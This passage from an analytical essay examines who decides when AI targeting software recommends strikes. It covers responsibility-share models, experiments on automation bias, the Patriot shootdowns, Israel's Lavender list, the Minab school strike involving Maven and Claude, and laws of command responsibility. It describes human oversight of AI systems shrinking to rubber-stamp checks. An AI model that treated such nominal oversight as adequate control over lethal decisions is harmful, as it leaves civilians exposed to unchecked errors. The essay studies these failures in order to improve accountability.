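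Her share is therefore about 0.29. It falls to about 0.08 if she departs from the advice 1% of the time, and to zero if she never does. A share of 0.29 doesn't mean that she decided 29% of the cases, because rare departures are hard to predict and so contribute disproportionately to the uncertainty.

This measure tracks whether the person makes the outcomes less predictable, regardless of her reasons. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score 0, since anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her action. An officer who spent an hour checking each proposal, found them all sound and agreed would also score 0, as would one who approved them unread. The careful officer would have caught a bad proposal, but the two scores would differ only if some proposals were bad, which is one reason to consider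 audits with planted errors.

The score also depends on which cases the analyst counts. The colonel in the earlier example approves 398 of every 400 drafts. If every draft recommends a strike, the recommendation never varies, so it can't help predict her two refusals, and the formula gives her a share of 1. But if the software also dismissed 400 other objects, none of which she struck, and the analyst includes those, the recommendation predicts nearly every outcome. Her share then falls to about 0.02, although her conduct is the same. A sound measurement would therefore have to include the objects the software filtered out.

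### When a small share is sensible

Douer and Meyer apply their formula to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who can always overrule it. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has some information of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, measured on a standard statistical scale, her share of the responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. In both cases, she seldom has a good reason to overrule the machine.

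The model treats an operator in the loop the same as one on the loop, because she has the same information and the same final say in both cases. But it leaves out time, and an operator who must intervene within four seconds may in practice have no say. It also assumes that the machine and its users behave consistently, so it would fit poorly in the first days of a war, when the behavior of both may be changing.

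The operator's share rises if she and the software's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. When their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten, her share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even if the machine is three times as good as she is. A commander who considers a civilian death far more serious than the designers did therefore has good reason to overrule software that is better than she is at identifying targets.

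Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students inspected items from an imaginary factory, each shown as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed how an automated system had classified each item before the student accepted or rejected the item. Each student used one system that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87%. The researchers varied the overlap so that half the students were about as good at the task as the weaker system and the other half about as good as the better one.

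| Student's own ability | System's accuracy | Share predicted by the model | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were fairly close except in the second row. Students with lower ability should have left almost everything to the better system, but they kept overruling it. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the signal. This is clearer evidence of distrust in good advice than the aircraft study provides. It also shows that a large human share can be a sign of bad decisions. An army that set a minimum share for its officers might get more mistakes.

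### Judging first, and taking more time

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for overreliance either make people consider the evidence for themselves or show how certain the model is.

Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a simple way to make them consider the evidence. The aircraft and drone experiments both did this, yet Holbrook and colleagues' participants still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. Answering first therefore doesn't guarantee an independent final decision, although it reveals when the machine has changed someone's mind. Neither experiment included a group that saw the recommendation first, so they can't show how much answering first helped.

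The machine may influence even a person's first judgement if they have used it before. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. An officer who has used the same targeting software for a year might interpret a raw image the way the software would.

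Making a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation takes seconds when identifying an aircraft as friendly, but much longer when making a plan. In DASH 3, a U.S. Air Force experiment in September 2025, people typically needed about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable. Nellis Air Force Base reports that AI systems produced theirs in under a minute and that the best system reached 97%. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover such a scenario, so the comparison may overstate the software's advantage. Even so, requiring the staff to finish its own plan first would give up most of the time saved, and might leave the commander comparing a good plan with a poor one. She could instead write down what she wants to achieve, and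 what would make her refuse, before she opens the software's plan. That might take two minutes, but it would test the plan's purpose and limits more than its details.

More time helps people judge a recommendation only if they can use it to find out something new, for example by opening the original video or calling the unit nearest the target. In the drone experiment, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so they don't isolate the effect of time.

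Commanders also hope to save time with AI. In an earlier Air Force experiment, DASH 2, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. According to Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions for one minute each would take 100 hours. For one tool, one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Finding such a flaw before an operation would take none of the officer's time, and could do more good than asking a tired officer to check recommendations more carefully during it.

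### Training, displayed uncertainty and second sources

Training also shifts the effort to before the operation. The West Point result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. Cadets differ from other young adults in many ways, and they scored 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, and cadets still made fewer errors. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. If training helped, the useful part may have been practice in making consequential decisions, not lessons about algorithms. A trial that randomly assigned officers to different courses could test this.

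A commander can read a confidence score in a second or two, and people do respond to such signals. West Point cadets switched 8.5% of the time when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows that cadets listen to claims about reliability, and they might listen equally to false ones. Members of the public barely distinguished between the two labels.

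*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which overstating an AI's confidence could improve people's accuracy, apparently because they followed good advice more often. An army that cared only about results might be tempted to exaggerate the software's confidence, which would make its officers' approval less independent. Explaining each recommendation may not solve this problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have found that explanations don't help or even increase overreliance. A fluent explanation takes longer to read than a confidence score and may just be more persuasive.

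A second source can supply new evidence if it is independent. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study received two opposing recommendations, but both came from the same assistant, one after the other, and most of those who had followed the first then changed their answers again. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time, so that people have to weigh them. In a headquarters, this might mean putting the best case against a strike beside the case for it. Reading both could take a few minutes. Sending another drone or asking a patrol to look could take an hour, during which the launcher might leave or fire. Commanders could accept that delay only for fixed targets and for strikes that endanger many civilians, but they would then need a way to identify those strikes without relying on the same software.

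### From the laboratory to the command post

The most transferable finding is probably that people defer more when they are unsure and can't check the advice. The drone experiment shows this most clearly, although Holbrook and colleagues didn't design their task to imitate real targeting procedures. Deferring in this way also makes sense for anyone with limited information. The percentages are much less likely to transfer. Nobody in these studies was approving a real strike, and the cadets were in their early twenties and lacked a commander's experience. A commander can also postpone the decision or ask for more information, whereas the participants could only keep or change an answer.

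Other people in the room, such as a legal adviser or an intelligence officer, may notice what the commander misses, but each may also assume that somebody else has checked. The aircraft and drone experiments tested individuals, so they can't show which effect is stronger. They also couldn't detect the triage trap, because every participant saw every aircraft and every image. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert.

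The experiments also used unusually inaccurate advice. About half of the recommendations in the aircraft study were wrong, and the robot's advice in the drone study was random. An army would probably not buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. After weeks of sound recommendations, an officer may check them less because checking seems a waste of time. The 8.3% measured at West Point could therefore be too low for officers who use a reliable system every day.

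## What have recent wars shown about who decided?

Strikes are harder to study than experiments, in which researchers know the right answer and record every response. After a strike, outsiders see mainly the damage, the records are usually secret, and the people who know most may be under investigation. Researchers can still compare cases by asking what the system produced, what people did and how long they had, what went wrong, and how much anyone could reconstruct afterwards.

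### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. On 2 April, another unit's display showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A battery brought its launchers to readiness while its system was in automatic mode, and the system fired, destroying a U.S. Navy F/A-18.

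The first crew accepted the machine's classification without a good way to check it. Britain's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much broader than the threat in Iraq required, that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. In the second case, people readied the weapon, but nobody seems to have chosen to fire at that moment. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Investigators could work out this much because each case involved a few crews and a few minutes, and because the dead served in forces that could demand answers.

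### Lavender and the 20-second check

The evidence from Gaza concerns a whole bombing campaign, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation of the Lavender system by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It looked for patterns common among known militants, such as frequent changes of phone. Early in the war, its list of suspects reached 37,000 people. A companion system called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a suspect entered his family home.

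About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. Their superiors then essentially asked them to treat Lavender's classification as an order, and didn't require them to examine the intelligence behind it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

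If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. The officers described mistakes involving police, civil-defence workers, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. Sometimes a bomb hit a house hours after the alert, when the suspect had already left. The officers also said that commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, a limit that Lavender did not set and that a perfectly accurate list would not have changed.

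The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The army's account and the officers' account contradict each other about what the system produced. They could both be true about how targets were reviewed, because the officers may not have followed the directives.

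If the officers are right, their superiors made much of the decision before any individual case arose, by adopting Lavender's list wholesale. That choice gave the system's output something like the force of an order. It resembled a standing authorisation, and the 20-second check added little to it. The testimony comes from only six people, but some of them had taken part in what they described, which makes invention less likely. The army could settle some of the dispute by publishing its logs, but perhaps not all of it, because the officers say it usually didn't check afterwards whether a strike on a junior suspect had killed him.

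### The strike on the school in Minab

American commanders first publicly tied AI to particular strikes in February 2024. According to Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets among the more than 85 struck in Iraq and Syria. Two years later, the United States used Maven on a far larger scale against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

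On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) places the strike at around 10:45, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, as parents were hurrying to take their children home.

Outsiders can verify much of what happened. Satellite images show that the school building once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that a barrier separated it from the base by 2016. Images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) also show public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls. The school had its own website. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and only the United States used Tomahawks in this war. Officials told the newspaper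 in March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports two Tomahawk hits. Just Security, a law and policy website, describes three hits, the second on a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved the pupils.

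The most carefully documented death toll comes from Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). The group has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, and that Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, with more than 100 of the dead under 12. Some reports may have confused the total with the number of children, since 168 is given for both.

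### How an old record became a target

The rest of the account comes largely from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation. They broadly agree that the mistake began with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the military with intelligence on foreign forces. The DIA still listed the building as a military site when it passed its data to Central Command, where officers used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the official target database as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

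An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database, so the correction never reached it. The military reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. Connected systems can have a different problem, because they can lose the record of where a target came from as they pass it along.

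If CNN's reporting is correct, a second warning did reach the people preparing the strikes. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's account that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that some records needed checking again, but senior commanders set them aside and approved the strikes. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites such as this one largely unverified. That order made sense for tracking where targets were, but it could miss a change in how a building was used.

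Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources said the commanders had ignored the alerts for "expediency". The alerts reached the system the commanders were using, but showed only that records were old. The analyst's note was about this site, but apparently never reached the commanders. A commander could therefore have known that the information might be wrong without knowing that the building was a school.

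People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site then went into Maven with its old label, along with other possible targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Investigators also found that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the target databases but didn't carry over into Maven, so a clean entry looked like a verified one. No public account confirms this, but it would explain how commanders could pass over warnings while staff later in the process relied on software to provide them.

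Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. The company has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence for contradictions and reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Such a check might have helped in Minab, but only if Maven could have used the analyst's note, recent images or public information about the school.

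### What people did, and in how long

American analysts and lawyers review a proposed target before a commander approves it. The Washington Post reports that the approving officer is usually a three-star general or admiral, or someone more senior for sensitive targets. The newspaper could not determine who had approved this target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Neither his statement nor Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance to senators establishes what the approving officer saw.

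Two checks might have caught the error. The first, target vetting, is an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether vetting took place. The second, a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, had become routine in recent years but wasn't mandatory. No such specialist examined the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team of specialists from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. The Los Angeles Times notes that such a review might still have missed the school.

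In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this through Maven in several minutes. Those times cover work on whole lists, and nobody has published how long any officer spent on the school in Minab. The average of 86 seconds per target, mentioned earlier, doesn't show this either, because planners had worked on the target lists well before the war, adding hundreds of locations in the final weeks. Someone might have studied the school's entry for an hour in January or never opened it.

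### Did AI nominate the school?

The school was classified as a military site in an old database entry that people had failed to correct. No public evidence shows that AI found the school and classified it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. No one has reported that Maven's image recognition mistook the school for something else. An Air Force Times article that discusses Minab cites 2024 figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, but those figures don't explain an error in a written record.

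The evidence is stronger that software helped move the site from a large pool of possible targets to the first day's list. The people involved in the investigation described this to Bloomberg, but their account leaves out how it happened. An officer might have asked Maven for every Revolutionary Guard naval facility, in which case the software did little more than search a database. Or a ranking formula might have put the site above hundreds of others, which would give the software a much larger part in the choice.

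Claude's role is less certain. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, powered part of the American version of Maven at the time. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, and that the pairing with Claude sped up the campaign. The Decoder says that Claude, within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times, Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and doesn't directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. Nothing published links a particular output from Claude to the school.

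The military might well have hit the school in Minab without Maven. The United States made a very similar mistake without AI in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Maven may still have made the error harder to catch. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, officials close to the investigation were blaming overreliance on AI, alongside the old data, the rushed timetable and the staff cuts. The earlier officials may have been talking about where the mistake came from, and the later ones about why nobody stopped it. When staff spend hours preparing a list, they have more chances to wonder about a sports field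 in a satellite image. But old records had also misled people who worked slowly, so it is hard to say how much those hours would have helped.

This evidence doesn't support calling the strike a de facto machine decision. The administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and commanders reportedly chose to use records they knew might be outdated. Software probably influenced which of the recorded sites became first-day targets, but it did not create the false belief about this one.

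### An investigation that remains unpublished

The Pentagon formally opened its investigation in March. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that Central Command appointed a general officer from outside the command to lead it. He submitted his findings in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was coming to an end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By September it had been all but complete for several months, officials told Bloomberg, but the Pentagon had not released the report and still described the strike as under investigation. There has been no sign of a release since.

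Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon to release its report on the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) describe one such demand, made in July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Later that month, Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth how analysts could report doubts about a target and why this target had stayed on the list for years. Kaine (2026) also asked who still had to approve the report, and requested answers by 14 August. When asked in July whether he would release the report, President Trump said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted that anyone could ever establish what had happened. Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six* reports that Democrats plan their own investigations into the war after they take control of Congress in January 2027.

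The military has also skipped a step it normally takes after a notable strike. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which establish what the missiles hit. In the third stage, the DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered it to do so as of early July. They also said Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, even though the lessons could have helped commanders still planning strikes. An American official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

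Even a finished report may not show what the software contributed. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* lists questions that the commander should ask the investigating officer, including what the intended target was, why any misidentification occurred and what precautions people took. None is specifically about what a system recommended or what its users saw. The article also cites a study of more than 200 earlier American investigations into civilian harm, which found that investigators relied mainly on internal records and rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site. That approach would be especially risky in Minab, because the error came from an internal record.

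In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to verify the target, and did not need to establish Maven's role to do so.

### Overriding the machine

If CNN's sources are right, the clearest sign of a human decision in the Minab case is that commanders overrode the software's alerts. A commander can override a good warning, much as the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification, even though people usually discuss overrides as a safeguard against bad recommendations.

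The best-known case of an officer rightly disbelieving a machine dates from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because ground radar had not confirmed the launches and he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

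Petrov was judging a report of an attack rather than a recommendation to launch one, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. But he had a second source of information and a clear idea of what a real attack should look like, which people approving a strike from a list may lack.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the organisers gave an example of restraint from Iraq. In 2004, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He noticed panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. No software had recommended an attack, so this wasn't an override, but a look of panic is the kind of evidence that may never reach a headquarters screen. Successful overrides are hard to find because a strike that didn't happen leaves no damage to investigate. Unless the system records refused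 recommendations, the public will hear mostly about accepted ones.

### The capacity to investigate

A military has to collect cases of mistakes to learn how often AI contributes to them. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. A May review by the department's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed to abolish or shrink much of the programme. By the end of September 2025, the plan's deadline, the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

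By April 2026 the Secretary had still not announced a decision on the proposals, but parts of the department had already acted as if he had made one. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, and many specialists had left or moved to other work. The Army had stopped paying for a data platform that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. It had also stopped funding instructors for red teams, groups that challenge a plan's assumptions and look for mistaken targets. Red teams might catch an error before a strike, and the platform would help people find patterns in errors afterwards.

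The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but said a plan to ensure compliance was unnecessary. The Joint Staff disputed some of the findings but, according to the inspector general, offered no new evidence. The review covers the whole civilian-harm programme and doesn't examine Minab or measure the effect of AI.

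The Intercept (2026) points out that the review came out the same day the top American commander in the war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned platform could have helped corroborate them. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the review a "whitewash" that understated the damage to the programme. Just Security notes concerns about the new inspector general's political independence but finds that much of the review matches earlier outside research.

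At the September hearing, House members on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* panel took up the same problem for AI and put Abraham's article on Lavender in the record. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told them that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control. She wanted tests of AI systems to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that even a careful audit may not reveal how a complex statistical system produced a particular recommendation.

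Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without that information, nobody can say whether failures like the one at Minab are rare or usually go unnoticed, or whether strikes planned with AI go wrong more often than others. Feldstein also pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, so better data might show that it prevents some mistakes. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch noted that the public often learns about military AI from journalists and whistleblowers.

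Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International wants the Pentagon to tell Congress whether AI contributed to an incident that harmed civilians, Military Times reports. The Pentagon must already send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but the law doesn't specifically require it to include this information. A yes or no would not be enough for Minab. "Yes" could mean that software had found the school and labeled it a naval base, or that it had returned an old entry in response to a search. Congress would need to know which records went into the system, what came out, and what the approving officer saw.

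## Who is answerable when the machine in effect decided?

The law has no special category for a decision that a machine in effect made. A court would look at what each person did, knew and could have prevented, and would consider separately whether the state had broken its own obligations. An army can violate the law of war without any of its members committing a war crime, and an officer can be guilty of neglecting her duty even if nobody committed a more serious offence.

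Most of the rules come from two treaties. Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions limits how parties to a conflict may attack. The Rome Statute (1998) created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. The United States is a party to neither, but it accepts several of the Protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states that never ratified the treaty.

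### The commander who approved

A commander who approves a strike is directly liable if the strike is a war crime and she had the required state of mind. The most relevant crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so if the target was a building, a prosecutor would have to prove that she meant to attack it and knew it was civilian. If she honestly believed that a school was a barracks, the charge fails, even if her belief was careless.

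Some courts have applied a lower standard. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) cites a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without justification. Legal scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and the American military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Whether an approval is a crime could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

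Machines make a defendant's state of mind harder to prove. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) makes this point about autonomous weapons, whose behaviour may surprise the people who deployed them. With decision-support systems, a prosecutor can at least point to a person who approved the strike, but that person may have known only what was on the screen.

A known error rate also makes it harder to decide what a commander intended. Israeli officers said that a sample of Lavender's names was about 90% correct. Suppose a commander knows this and approves 100 strikes from such a list. Each target is probably a militant, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so she can be practically certain that some are wrong. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if she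 knows it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and a prosecutor could argue that this covers the mistaken strikes. The defence would reply that she aimed only at suspected militants, not at civilians. The prosecutor's argument is stronger against a superior who adopted the whole list than against an officer who spent 20 seconds on one name.

### Command responsibility without a human subordinate

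Commanders can also be liable for crimes they didn't order. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission convicted of failing to control Japanese troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I now covers superiors who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to teach their troops the law, stop and report breaches, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

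Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets the test for criminal liability. To convict a military commander, a prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under her effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the proper authorities;
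- the crime resulted from her failure to control those forces properly.

The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that subordinates are people, so it is hard to apply to a commander who ignored her software's faults, even though "should have known" is a much easier standard to meet than intent. A program has no intent and cannot commit a war crime. If it wrongly labels a school as a barracks and everyone believes it, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. She can switch a program off, but she cannot punish it or refer it to a prosecutor. The doctrine also addresses commanders who let other people commit crimes, whereas a commander who approves a recommendation takes part in the attack herself.

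Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the software. If an analyst knowingly labels a hospital as a barracks in the system, a commander who should have known may be liable for failing to stop him. The doctrine does not apply when everyone involved was honestly mistaken.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility. Courts would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and could treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too. Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely, with the system treated as a "digital co-perpetrator". They prefer both ideas to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

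Their proposals would reach people whom current law probably misses, but judges would have to stretch that law to adopt them. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defendant would surely argue that calling a program a subordinate does exactly that. An engineer in an office also has no effective control over an artillery battery. Accessory liability is closer to existing law because it depends on what a person knew, but an accessory normally helps someone else commit a crime. If the only other perpetrator is a program, the court would again have to treat a program as a person.

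### The subordinate who obeyed

A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can seldom use the order as a defence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows the defence of superior orders only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. It excludes the defence for genocide and crimes against humanity. American courts-martial apply a similar test, rejecting the defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful.

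An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but the battery crew in the river example could not tell from their screen that a family was in the shed. They would probably not need the defence, because they did not intend to attack civilians. The less information an order contains about its target, the safer the crew is in court, but the less able they are to catch a mistake.

### Must a soldier obey software?

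Suppose a colonel has authorised an AI agent to direct drone crews in one zone, and the agent sends a crew an instruction that the colonel has never seen. The instruction can bind the crew only if it counts as an exercise of the colonel's command authority.

Under American military law, an order can take any form and reach the soldier by any means, as long as he can understand it. A colonel can therefore send her orders by computer. But the offence of disobeying an individual order concerns orders "issued by a member of the armed forces". If the colonel approved a software agent's instruction, she issued it, but if she only set limits in advance, a prosecutor would have to argue that her authorisation and the agent's message together amount to her order.

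That argument is convincing for some instructions. A standing order to man the guns when the alarm sounds binds soldiers even if a sensor sets off the alarm, because the commander decided in advance what they must do. An agent that chooses which crew goes where also supplies part of the order's content, so the comparison with a standing order is weaker. Still, if the instruction falls clearly within the colonel's limits and she has told her crews to follow the agent, they probably have to obey. An instruction outside those limits binds nobody, just as a delegated signature has no force beyond the delegation.

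The crew may not know which kind of instruction they have received. American military courts can infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier refuses one at his own risk. If he obeys and the agent had exceeded its limits, he may not be able to use the defence of superior orders, because no superior gave the order. He would have to argue that he honestly mistook the message for the colonel's. A sensible crew would follow routine instructions and call a human officer about any that seemed outside the zone or directed force at a doubtful target. The colonel could make this easier by telling them in advance which messages count as her orders.

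### The staff and the officials who bought the system

Legal duties begin well before an attack is approved. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, including the staff who prepare targets, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Marta Bo, a legal researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), explains that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and can have it flag the age of the data and prompt further checks. She argues that failing to configure these settings properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

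Natali Gbele argues similarly in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that if a headquarters relies on AI to verify targets, its commanders must assess the system's reliability as well as the target. Placing a person at the end of the process is not enough if a poorly tested system selected what that person sees. On this view, the engineers' threshold in the river example, which excluded 2,960 objects, is both a legal and a technical matter.

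But failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. Military discipline covers a wider range of failures. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, a service member commits dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. A prosecutor would not have to prove intent to harm civilians.

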